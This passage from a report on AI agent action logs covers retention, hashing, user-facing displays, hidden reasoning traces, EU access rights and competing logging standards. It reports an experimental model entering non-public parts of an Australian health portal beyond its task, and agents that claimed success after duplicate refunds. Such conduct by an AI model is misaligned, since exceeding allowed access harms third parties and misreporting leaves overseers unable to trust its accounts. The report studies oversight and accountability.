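Once the shop destroys the encryption key, every copy of the content becomes unreadable, including any on an old backup tape. The shop can do this even if the log is in write-once storage, which AWS recommends for compliance logs and where nobody can erase an entry before its retention period ends. The method fails if somebody has copied the key or saved the decrypted text, for example in a spreadsheet made for an earlier complaint.

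AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the deployer of a high-risk agent classifies its action log as operational and follows these periods, it will delete the log too early, because even 90 days is only half the AI Act's six-month minimum.

The shop may need to keep some logs longer than these schedules allow. When it learns of the double refund, it should stop deleting records and destroying keys for that run, and for any other run that shared its memories or delegated the task. It should also ask the model supplier and the payment service to save their records, since the supplier may delete its copy within days. The log should show who ordered the extension, why, and when somebody will review it, because temporary extensions otherwise tend to become permanent.

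### Why a hash doesn't hide a phone number

Replacing a phone number with its hash doesn't hide the number, though some developers treat it as hidden. A hash function can't be run backwards, but there are so few possible phone numbers that an attacker can hash them all and look for the one that matches the log.

A ten-digit number has at most 10¹⁰ possible values. At a billion guesses a second, which one modern graphics card can exceed, the search takes

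10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

Hashed refund amounts are far easier to guess. There are only 10,000 possible amounts between $0.01 and $100.00, so an attacker can try them all in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Adding the order number to the amount before hashing makes no difference if the attacker knows that number, because they can include it in every guess.

Hash chains and Merkle trees can leak data in the same way. When the shop uses a Merkle tree to prove that one entry belongs to a batch, the proof includes a fingerprint computed directly from another customer's entry. If the recipient can work out everything in that entry except a four-digit order number and an amount of up to $100, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million combinations, and the recipient can try them all in a tenth of a second.

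Adding a secret to the input prevents this. The shop has two main choices:

- A keyed hash, H(*k*, phone number), uses one secret key *k* for many entries. The same number always gives the same code, so the shop can find all of a customer's runs. Anyone who steals *k* can start guessing again, and while the shop holds *k*, European law will generally treat the codes as personal data.
- A random value *r* for each item gives H(*r*, amount). Two refunds of $80 then have different codes, and if *r* has 128 random bits, an attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each possible amount. The shop stores *r* beside the original value and deletes both together.

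The second choice also lets the shop delete content without breaking its hash chain. If each log entry holds the code in place of the content, the chain covers only the code, which the shop keeps after deleting the content. A reader can still verify that nobody has changed the entries, and the deleted content can no longer be guessed.

### A retention budget

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs a day, with 50 calls in each run and 20 kilobytes of log per call. Each day's log is

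10,000 × 50 × 20 KB = 10,000,000 KB = 10 GB.

Six calendar months can last 184 days, so deleting logs after 180 days could fall short of the AI Act's minimum. At 10 GB a day, 184 days of logs take up 1.84 TB. After that the total stays level, because the company deletes one old day of logs for each new one. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storage costs about $37 a month, or about $110 with three copies.

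The figure of 20 kilobytes applies only if the harness stores just what each call adds. If it saved the whole growing prompt with each call, a run of 50 calls would take 25.5 times as much space. The daily total would rise to 255 GB and the six-month total to about 47 TB.

For most companies, then, storage is cheap enough that it shouldn't decide the matter. The number of readable conversations is a better measure of what a theft would expose. Suppose that 1 KB of each call's 20 KB holds the basic fields, such as the time, tool, amount, permission and result, and that the other 19 KB holds the content. The company could choose among these plans:

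| Plan | Storage once the total is level | Runs with readable content |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for 184 days | 1.84 TB | 1,840,000 |
| Content for 30 days, basic fields for 184 days | 0.38 TB | 300,000 |
| Content for 90 days, basic fields for seven years | 2.13 TB | 900,000 |

The third plan takes the most space but exposes fewer than half as many conversations as the first. It would suit a refund agent, since a bank can take up to 30 days to return a failed refund and a customer may not notice a mistake until the next statement. The basic fields still identify customers, so the company needs a reason to keep them for seven years, such as a tax or accounting rule.

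Keeping a few logs longer adds very little storage. If the company keeps one run in every thousand for two years, it stores ten extra runs a day at 1 MB each, or about 7.3 GB in total.

For a high-risk agent, the second and third plans are legally doubtful. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs the system generates, with no exception for the larger parts. A company could argue that prompts and replies aren't part of the log, or that data protection law requires it to delete them sooner. Until a court or regulator settles this, it is safer to encrypt the content, restrict who can open it, and keep all of it for the full six months.

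## Giving users access to the log

The shop can keep a complete and accurate log that the customer never sees. Companies that give users access to their logs do so in four main ways, which suit different people.

A live view shows each step as it happens, such as the web page the agent has open or the command it is running. It is for someone who can step in, for example before the agent pays for something. A plain-language activity list shows a customer or an employee afterwards what the agent did, usually with one line per action. An exportable transcript is a file of the prompts, replies, tool calls and results that a developer can search, or a court's expert can examine, without the company's software. An administrator's audit feed sends an organisation's security or compliance team entries about everyone's use of agents, often without the conversation text.

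All four forms of access should draw on the same stored entries. If the shop's activity list came from the agent's own summary and its audit feed came from the harness, the two could show different numbers of refunds, and the customer would see only the agent's less reliable count.

### What the leading products provide

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all give consumers some account of what an agent did, but developers and paying organisations get more. The table shows the arrangements as of 2025 and early 2026. Suppliers often change their defaults, so buyers should check the current terms.

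| Company | Consumer | Developer | Business administrator | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's agent narrates its steps beside a live view of its browser; users can export their chats | Codex saves session files on the user's machine | ChatGPT Enterprise can pass conversations and their details to compliance software | Summary |
| Anthropic | Claude displays its tool use in the chat; users can export their chats | Claude Code saves session files on the user's machine and deletes them after 30 days by default | Owners of a Claude Enterprise account can export audit logs for the past 180 days | Summary, for Claude 4 models |
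| Google | Gemini keeps activity for 18 months by default; users can export it | The Gemini API returns tool calls, which developers can log themselves | Workspace administrators can search and export Gemini conversations | Summary |
| Microsoft | Copilot keeps conversations for 18 months by default; users can export them | Copilot Studio maps the steps of a run and keeps transcripts for 30 days by default | Microsoft Purview keeps audit records for 180 days by default, without the conversation's text | Depends on the product and the model behind it |

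A chat export is an action log only if it includes every tool call with its arguments and result. Consumers can't easily check this because they have no second record to compare the export with, but developers who run the harness on their own machine can copy the session file before the software deletes it.

Administrators often get a broad record that lacks detail. Purview's audit record identifies the user, the time and the files that Copilot consulted, but an administrator who needs the text of the conversation has to find it with a separate search tool. A company may also release a product before its audit logs cover it. When Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, it warned on its help pages that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the interface for compliance software. It advised customers not to use Cowork for regulated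 work.

### The wider market

The best survey of agents in general is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Ten of the 30 gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

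"Visible reasoning" here may mean a summary rather than the raw trace, because the leading suppliers mostly displayed summaries by the end of 2025. The researchers also relied on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products may therefore offer more than the Index lists, although few users will benefit from features they can't find in the documentation.

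A live view is of limited use if the user can't act on what it shows. Five of the 30 agents had a "watch mode" for critical actions, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop. But Staufer and colleagues found no way for users to intervene in Perplexity's Comet or the agent from Browser Use once a task had started. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

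The Index also helps explain why a shop may be unable to give its customers a full record. A shop that uses HubSpot's agent builder, for example, sets up the agent but can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use the builder. The shop and HubSpot each hold part of the record, but the end user has a contract only with the shop.

### The dispute over hidden reasoning

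Developers give three main reasons for withholding the raw reasoning trace. The most commercial is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's written reasoning. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of the o1 model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. If so, hiding the trace makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

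Developers also object to showing users unfiltered text. A trace can contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out, or unflattering guesses about the user. When Anthropic made the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible in February 2025, it warned that people could study the text to find ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic switched to showing summaries with the Claude 4 models three months later.

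Their remaining reason is that pressure to make a visible trace look good could distort it, a worry Korbak and colleagues share. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it wanted to leave the trace untouched for monitoring, so it couldn't make the trace presentable enough for users.

Users reply that they can't check a summary. Another model usually writes it and may leave out the one sentence that matters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected in 2024 that OpenAI was hiding key details of how the model had handled his prompts. Developers complained in 2025 when Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, because they had been using the raw text to find faults in their software. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for the full hidden text, so customers can't verify that part of their bill.

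The developers have good reasons not to publish every trace, but those reasons are much weaker against showing traces to an auditor bound to secrecy. OpenAI let METR and Redwood read raw traces on its premises after the Hugging Face break-in, so such access is practical. A fair compromise would be to give users summaries and give auditors supervised access to the originals. Customers can keep the encrypted reasoning that Codex returns, since an auditor or a court could later ask OpenAI to decrypt it.

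None of these reasons justifies hiding what the agent did. A competitor would gain little from training a model on a list of tool calls, arguments and results, and users need that list more than they need the agent's reasoning.

### Whether people read and understand it

Readers can misunderstand even the raw trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which earlier step in a piece of reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the right answers by changing steps and observing the effect on the rest. Participants chose correctly 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when most participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 42% of the time. A customer who reads the refund agent's trace may therefore form a clear but wrong idea of how the agent reached its decision.

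Showing users an agent's plan can cause similar problems. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could change the agent's plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Stepping in helped when the plan was good, but participants readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. The tasks were simulated, and people may take more care when their own money is at risk.

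Evidence from real use suggests that users don't keep paying close attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. The figures don't show how many errors either group missed.

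Longer records can make this worse. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use commercial agents and found that the amount of text the agents produced was one of the main obstacles. Careful reading doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the volunteers in Dai and colleagues' study failed to spot most of the altered logs.

People catch more errors when checking is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when reading the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations as hard to follow as the maze made little difference. Solving a maze is very different from checking a bank refund, but the principle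 is useful for designing a log display, because customers can compare an amount with a bank statement far more easily than they can judge a paragraph of reasoning.

### The refund customer's view

These findings support a layered display. The top layer should give the outcome and anything still unresolved, in terms the customer can check. Each statement should link to the log entries behind it, and the full transcript should come below those entries. The model's reasoning should be in the lowest layer, labelled as the model's own words.

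After the payment service's notice at 14:09:30, the customer's view could have four lines:

1. You told us that you paid twice for order 5521.
2. Our agent sent two refunds of $80. The payment service has confirmed both, $160 in total.
3. We owed you only $80, so a member of staff is checking the second refund. You don't need to do anything yet.
4. See the entries behind this summary, or ask a person to correct it.

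Software should fill in these lines from the log's effect fields and the shop's order records. The agent shouldn't write them, since it might report success, as Li's agents usually did after a duplicate. At 14:03, when only entries 1 to 5 existed, line 2 should have read "We sent two refund requests. The payment service accepted one, and we don't yet know what happened to the other." A customer who read that would have been less surprised by a second payment.

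The link in line 4 opens the six entries in readable form. The shop can leave out its supplier prices, passwords and approval limits, but should mark each omission. Otherwise the customer can't tell a redaction from a gap in the log.

A correction needs its own entry. Suppose the customer replies that only one refund has reached their account. Staff should add the complaint to run 7f31, check the payment service's ledger, and then record what they find. They should leave the original entries unchanged, because a later investigator may need to know what the shop believed at 14:09.

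The shop can test the display before using it by showing some volunteers an accurate version and others a version with a planted mistake, such as a wrong amount. Both groups should also get the matching bank statement. The shop should then count the mistakes that people caught and the accurate versions that they wrongly reported. Asking customers whether they find the display clear would not measure how well they spot mistakes, since people can be comfortable with a summary that misleads them.

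### Legal rights to see the record

In the EU, a customer can also demand data that the shop hasn't chosen to display. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the first copy is free. The organisation must normally provide it within one month, but can take two more months for complex requests. The customer could ask for everything the shop holds about the refund, including the agent's messages and tool calls where these relate to the customer. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.

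The EU's Court of Justice has decided cases that bear on logs:

- In a 2023 case involving an Austrian credit agency, it held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. This may require extracts from documents or databases where the data would make no sense without them.
- In *Pankki S*, also from 2023, a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his records. The court held that he could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted them, but not normally the names of employees who were following instructions.
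- In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a person affected by an automated credit decision must receive an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A bare formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the two interests.

*Pankki S* protects employees because they have their own privacy rights. An agent has none, so the shop would have a weaker case for refusing to identify the agent that opened the customer's file, although the court hasn't ruled on this.

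These rights cover only the customer's personal data, so the shop could withhold the harness's version number or another customer's messages. The customer also can't use them to get data the shop has already deleted. The right to an explanation of an automated decision generally applies only when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, which an $80 refund probably doesn't have.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the refund customer probably couldn't. The Act doesn't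 let the applicant inspect the log to check whether the explanation is true.

### People who never used the agent

The refund customer at least knows an agent was involved. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Services Australia, which runs the portal, hadn't requested the research and didn't know about it.

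The dates come largely from government emails and messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Australian time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 am (June 18 in UTC, the international standard time) | The model gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
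| September 11, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| September 24 | The government tells the public |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the incident in its records, then another four weeks to tell the agency. It found the incident only because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The agency's systems hadn't detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

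The first notice was also unreliable about what the model had accessed. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on September 18 repeated this. On September 28, OpenAI published a fuller statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), in which it said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or may have used the word "credentials" differently. The difference mattered to Services Australia because an agency has to replace any credentials that an intruder has read. With the log entries, its staff could have checked which files the model opened.

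OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, and Services Australia searched its own logs to check OpenAI's account. But unlike the customer, the agency had no right to see the log. Privacy law would have been little help, since OpenAI found no sign that the model had accessed anyone's personal records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the model's access broke no current law.

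Websites often can't tell that an agent has visited. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only seven published stable identifying details and network addresses that a site could check, while six presented their traffic as ordinary human browsing. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from. These figures cover products on the market, whereas the Medicare model was still in training and evaluation. Chan and colleagues aimed their proposals at deployed agents, including those that a company uses only internally, because an agent's full effects may not be apparent during development. A scheme built on their definition could therefore have missed the Medicare model.

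OpenAI has since changed its practice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In a later case, the company alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

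That policy remains voluntary. On November 10, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but the one on reporting is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Even a duty to report to the government wouldn't necessarily give the affected organisation any log entries.

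The law should require both. The developer's first notice should go to a staffed security contact and list the requests the agent sent, the network addresses it used, the files it read or changed, and what the developer doesn't yet know. The times should include a time zone, because an analyst in Canberra who searched the portal's records for June 18, local time, would have been looking at the day before the breach.

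## Choosing a standard and finishing the missing ones

Two organisations may use different names for the same action, or the same name for different things, so a developer's log entries can confuse the people who receive them. Standards should prevent this, but there are many drafts for agent logs and no agreed record format. A company choosing among the drafts first needs to know how much approval each one has.

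### What each stage is worth

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the standards that computers use to communicate online. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. Each draft expires after six months unless somebody updates it, and carries a notice to cite it only as "work in progress".

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is an Internet-Draft that proposes a logging format. Its first page carries the IETF's name and lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that status is only the author's aim. The IETF's website lists the first version as an individual draft, which means the IETF has not endorsed it. To become a standard, a draft normally needs a working group to adopt and revise it, then a review across the IETF and approval by its steering group.

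An attempt to form an IETF working group on agent logs failed in 2026. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind, an engineer at Ericsson, asked for a session to set one up. She argued that existing logs, tracing systems and permission systems each capture part of what an agent does, but can't connect a user's request to the resulting actions in other organisations. The IETF declined her request on July 6. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants at another session that month strongly supported a working group on how agents communicate, but not its proposed scope.

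ISO and IEC, which publish international standards together, have a longer process. National standards bodies vote on a draft and then on a final draft, and ISO publishes the text if they approve it. The vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems, closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

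A European standard can have legal force that an ISO standard lacks. If the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard before it is cited may still be good practice, but it doesn't bring this presumption.

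The European logging standard for the AI Act, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, released the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment on May 28, 2026, more than 15 months later than planned. It plans to publish the final version on May 30, 2027. The first high-risk duties start on December 2, 2027, so companies would have about six months to adopt the standard. The Commission must cite the standard before following it gives companies a presumption of conformity, so they would have less time to adopt it with that benefit. A similar delay would push publication past the December deadline.

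Smith explains that the ISO standard supplies the technical basis and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. CEN's draft of the European standard lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents a company needs to apply it, so a provider of a high-risk agent should expect to use both.

A supplier's claim that its log is "aligned with" any of these texts is therefore weak evidence. A buyer should ask for the document's number, version and stage, and for a list of any requirements the supplier doesn't meet.

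### The candidates

Five texts deal directly with what goes into a log. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the international draft that became the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The others are CEN's draft, OpenTelemetry's conventions, Sharif's audit trail, and the signed receipt format in Sahu's *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026), submitted to the IETF in August.

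| Text | Scope | Required content | Reasoning | Tamper evidence | User access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Any AI system | Events that the company selects by risk, with some required information | No separate section | The company sets its own requirements | Sections on AI users and third parties | Final draft in June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI systems placed on the market or put into service | Events that serve the AI Act's purposes | No separate section | A section on log protection | Instructions for deployers | Out for comment from May 2026 |
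| OpenTelemetry | Calls to models, tools and agents | Names of the operation and the model's supplier | Optional, with message text | None | None | In development in early 2026 |
| Sharif | Each agent action | 12 fields, including agent, session, action and outcome | Optional hash | Hash chain; signature optional | None; offers export formats | Individual draft, expires February 2027 |
| Sahu | Each agent action | Seven fields, including action, details and success | None | Hash chain and signature | None; anyone with the receipts and the right key can check them | Individual draft, expires February 2027 |

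ISO/IEC's draft leaves most choices to the company. Its introduction says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The company has to assess the risks, decide which events matter, and explain and justify those decisions in its technical documentation. It also has to document how accurate its timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. An auditor could check all this, but two compliant companies could produce logs that nobody could compare.

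CEN's definitions are more specific. An event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so the missing reply to call A would count. But CEN defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and a loss of property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A shop's loss of $80 would be unlikely to qualify, so a shop that logged only what this standard requires might omit the refund altogether.

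CEN's draft also requires the provider of an agent that could cause irreversible harm to ensure that logs last long enough for somebody to identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical agent whose mistakes take years to emerge, that could be much longer than the Act's six months.

Of the five formats, Sharif's covers agents in the most detail. It has separate record types for tool calls, their replies, decisions, delegation to other agents and requests for human help. For high-risk systems, it requires a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent. This protects against a crash, as entry 2 does in the refund log. At higher security levels, it recommends that something other than the agent write the records.

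However, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores the values sent to a tool only as a hash. The entry for call A would contain neither $80 nor order 5521. The shop would have to keep those values in a second system, and an investigator without access to it could establish little. Someone could also recover content with few possible values, such as refund amounts, from its hash, although Sharif claims that nobody can.

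Sharif's worked example contains errors too. It labels one record as written before a sanctions check, but the record already includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds. The session identifiers aren't in the format the draft requires, so a strict validator would reject the whole example.

Sahu's format is smaller and allows amounts in its details field, although Sahu advises companies to leave out sensitive content. Each receipt includes a fingerprint of the previous line exactly as stored, so a reader can check the chain without converting the data to a standard form. Sahu acknowledges that the chain can't reveal unrecorded actions or receipts removed from the end.

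Sahu also compares the format with seven other individual drafts for signing or chaining records of agents' actions. A shop that adopts any of the eight today risks its customers, suppliers or auditors choosing a different one.

TRACE and AIUC-1 serve different purposes. TRACE, which moved to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, includes hardware-attested records, in which a protected chip confirms which software was running. These records can help show which harness wrote a log, but the harness could still have written something false. AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for companies that offer AI agents, and it covers logging among other practices. A certificate may reassure a buyer that logs exist, but it doesn't mean they use a common format.

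For now, the shop should use OpenTelemetry's names where they fit, because existing monitoring software can read them. It should turn on message content for refunds and add its own fields for amounts, permissions and effects. It can borrow the idea of a signed chain from Sahu's draft without committing to follow the draft. It should also write down what each field means, so that it can convert its old logs when a standard is ready.

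### An AI Act checklist that doesn't match the Act

Sharif's draft includes a checklist for Article 12 of the AI Act, which a buyer could easily mistake for legal guidance. Most of it is wrong:

| Sharif's account | The law |
|---|---|
| The Act applies in full from August 2, 2026 | High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards | Article 12(2) lists the purposes that logs must serve |
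| Article 12(1) requires the period of use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who checked it | Article 12(3) requires these, and only for systems that identify people at a distance |
| Article 12 sets the six-month retention period | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(4) deals with credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph; Articles 19 and 26 deal with financial institutions |

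CEN's draft supports this reading because it puts the period of use, database, input and reviewers in a section that covers only remote identification. The claim about recognised standards resembles a sentence that was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the final Act. The date was correct when Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026, but the EU changed it before the second version appeared in August.

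The fields in Sharif's checklist wouldn't meet the Act's requirements even for systems that identify people at a distance. Sharif lists the agent's name and the model's version as the "reference database", but in the Act, that term refers to the collection of faces or other data that the system searched. Sharif also lists a hash of the input, but the Act requires the input itself.

The draft also describes the two official logging standards incorrectly, calling ISO/IEC 24970 a standard for the life cycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 a standard for transparency. A company could still use the draft's record format, but it should get its legal requirements from the Act.

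### Two meanings of "success"

Two companies can use the same log format and still mean different things by the same field. Suppose two shops adopt Sahu's receipts, and each shop's agent makes the same double refund. The format requires a true-or-false field called "success" but defines it only as whether the action succeeded, so one shop could record the refund as true and the other as false.

| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 |
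|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "success" | The payment service replied that it had accepted the refund | The payment service confirmed that it had paid the refund |
| Call A | False | True |
| Call B | True | True |
| Refunds a reader would count | One, for $80 | Two, for $160 |

Both logs follow the format, and both chains verify. Suppose each shop owes 1,000 customers one refund each, and the agent pays ten of them twice in this way. Shop 1's log would have 1,000 successes and shop 2's would have 1,010, because only shop 2 checked. A regulator who compared the counts would find ten overpayments at shop 2 and none at shop 1, although both shops lost the same amount.

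The field allows only two values, and neither is right for call A at 14:02:41, when the outcome was unknown. To record the outcome accurately, Shop 2 has to wait for the payment service's notice at 14:09:30 before completing its receipt. If its harness crashes before then, it has no receipt for call A.

Sharif's format allows five outcomes, including "timeout". It defines "success" to mean that the action completed as intended, but also uses it in records written before the action, where it means only that the agent had permission to proceed. With one record before each call and one after it, the double refund would produce three successes and one timeout. A reader who counted successes without checking when each record was written would find three refunds instead of two.

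To fix this, the standard should split the field into three, as the refund log does: whether the agent had permission, what the service replied, and what took effect. It should also include sample runs with the correct entries for each, because two programmers can read the same definition differently.

### The remaining work

NIST could host this work. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. That month its cybersecurity centre also released a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents, in which it asked how organisations should identify agents, limit what they can do, and keep records that connect their actions to a person's approval. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, but doesn't include a log format for companies to adopt.

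*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, has the most detailed list of missing technical standards. It distinguishes four kinds of record: conversations with users, actions, delegations, and changes in what an agent is allowed to do. In its design, each organisation keeps its own records, and shared identifiers connect them. The list covers much of the work on formats and identifiers, but other tasks need different people.

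Shared names for actions are the easiest place to start. Sharif proposes a public register with seven types of action, but one of them, "tool call", covers both issuing a refund and checking a weather forecast. OpenTelemetry could maintain the general names, since developers already use its conventions. Payment companies should define "refund", "reversal" and "partial refund" themselves, because they know how these differ. Hospitals and airlines could do the same for their own actions.

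Identifiers that cross organisations need agreement among competitors, so the IETF is the natural place for them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending six pieces of information with each request:

- an identifier for the whole task
- an identifier for the event just before this one
- the agent now acting
- the person or organisation it acts for
- the delegation chain
- a reference to its current permissions

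In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The booking involved the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. If their records were linked, the user could find out which agent departed from the request and whom to ask for a refund.

The same identifiers can reveal who took part in a task and roughly how large it was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the delegation chain with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation. They acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened. Commercial contracts could deal with some refusals, for example by requiring a payment service that accepts requests from agents to return the shop's identifiers with each refund.

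Definitions have to distinguish stated reasons from inferred goals. Kühlewind and Birkholz use "intent" for what the user wanted, while Vispute and Kadam use it for the purpose an agent gives for a step. A reader who confused the two meanings could mistake the agent's explanation for the user's instruction. A standard should have separate fields for the user's request, the agent's stated reasons and any goal that an investigator infers. Each inferred goal should be recorded with the investigator's name and method. The ISO/IEC committee on AI could write these definitions with researchers who study reasoning traces.

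Tests of completeness need shared terms too. CEN defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, but Sharif's integrity check covers only existing records, so a log could pass it and still omit half of what the agent did. NIST already runs a programme that tests cryptographic software against known answers, and it could test harnesses in a similar way. The test set could recreate the situations in the shop's acceptance test, with an independent record of each run. Suppliers could then publish their coverage separately for payments, messages and lookups, since an average could hide a serious gap.

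Nobody has yet set a minimum for what the customer sees. ISO/IEC's draft has a section on access for AI users, but it defines an AI user as an organisation or entity that uses AI products, which describes the shop better than its customer. The minimum could include everything in the refund customer's view, plus a downloadable copy. Consumer regulators could require this, with help from groups such as ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work.

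Investigators need a legal right to see records as well as software to search them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a common way for auditors to search records by agent, tool, session or time, but only lawmakers can decide who may use it against a company's wishes. The law should set out which incidents justify access, how quickly the company must respond, whether investigators can read raw reasoning, and who decides on redactions. When METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI settled such questions, even though its own conduct was under review.

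### Whether to standardise now

The best argument for early standards is that companies are already buying agents. With a standard set of fields, buyers wouldn't have to negotiate them with each supplier, and investigators could compare incidents across products, although a common format wouldn't make companies share their logs. Waiting would also make agreement harder, because every company that builds its own format has a reason to resist a different one later.

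The case for waiting is that agents may outgrow a standard quickly. Sharif's second version, published less than five months after the first, added a mandatory field to show whether a record was made before or after the action. Programmers had already built working software on the first version, and their existing records would fail the new checks. If the first version had been binding, companies might have been stuck with a format that couldn't show whether a permission check came before a payment.

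A standard might also specify the wrong thing to record. Most current proposals are organised around tool calls, but logs of tool calls missed most of the faulty runs in Shah and Kathrotia's tests. A standard therefore shouldn't define a complete log as a list of tool calls.

Suppliers can gain from a standard that resembles their own products. One of Sharif's mandatory fields uses a scale of trust levels from a security protocol that Sharif also wrote. The two may work well together, but a public standard shouldn't make one supplier's protocol hard to avoid. Large companies can also send more people to standards meetings than consumer groups can, and people who don't know that agents affect them are unlikely to attend.

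Another danger is that suppliers will meet the standard's formal requirements without keeping accurate records. The two shops that define "success" differently would both pass a check that the field exists. If buyers care more about the certificate than about the accuracy of the records, suppliers will put their effort into getting certified.

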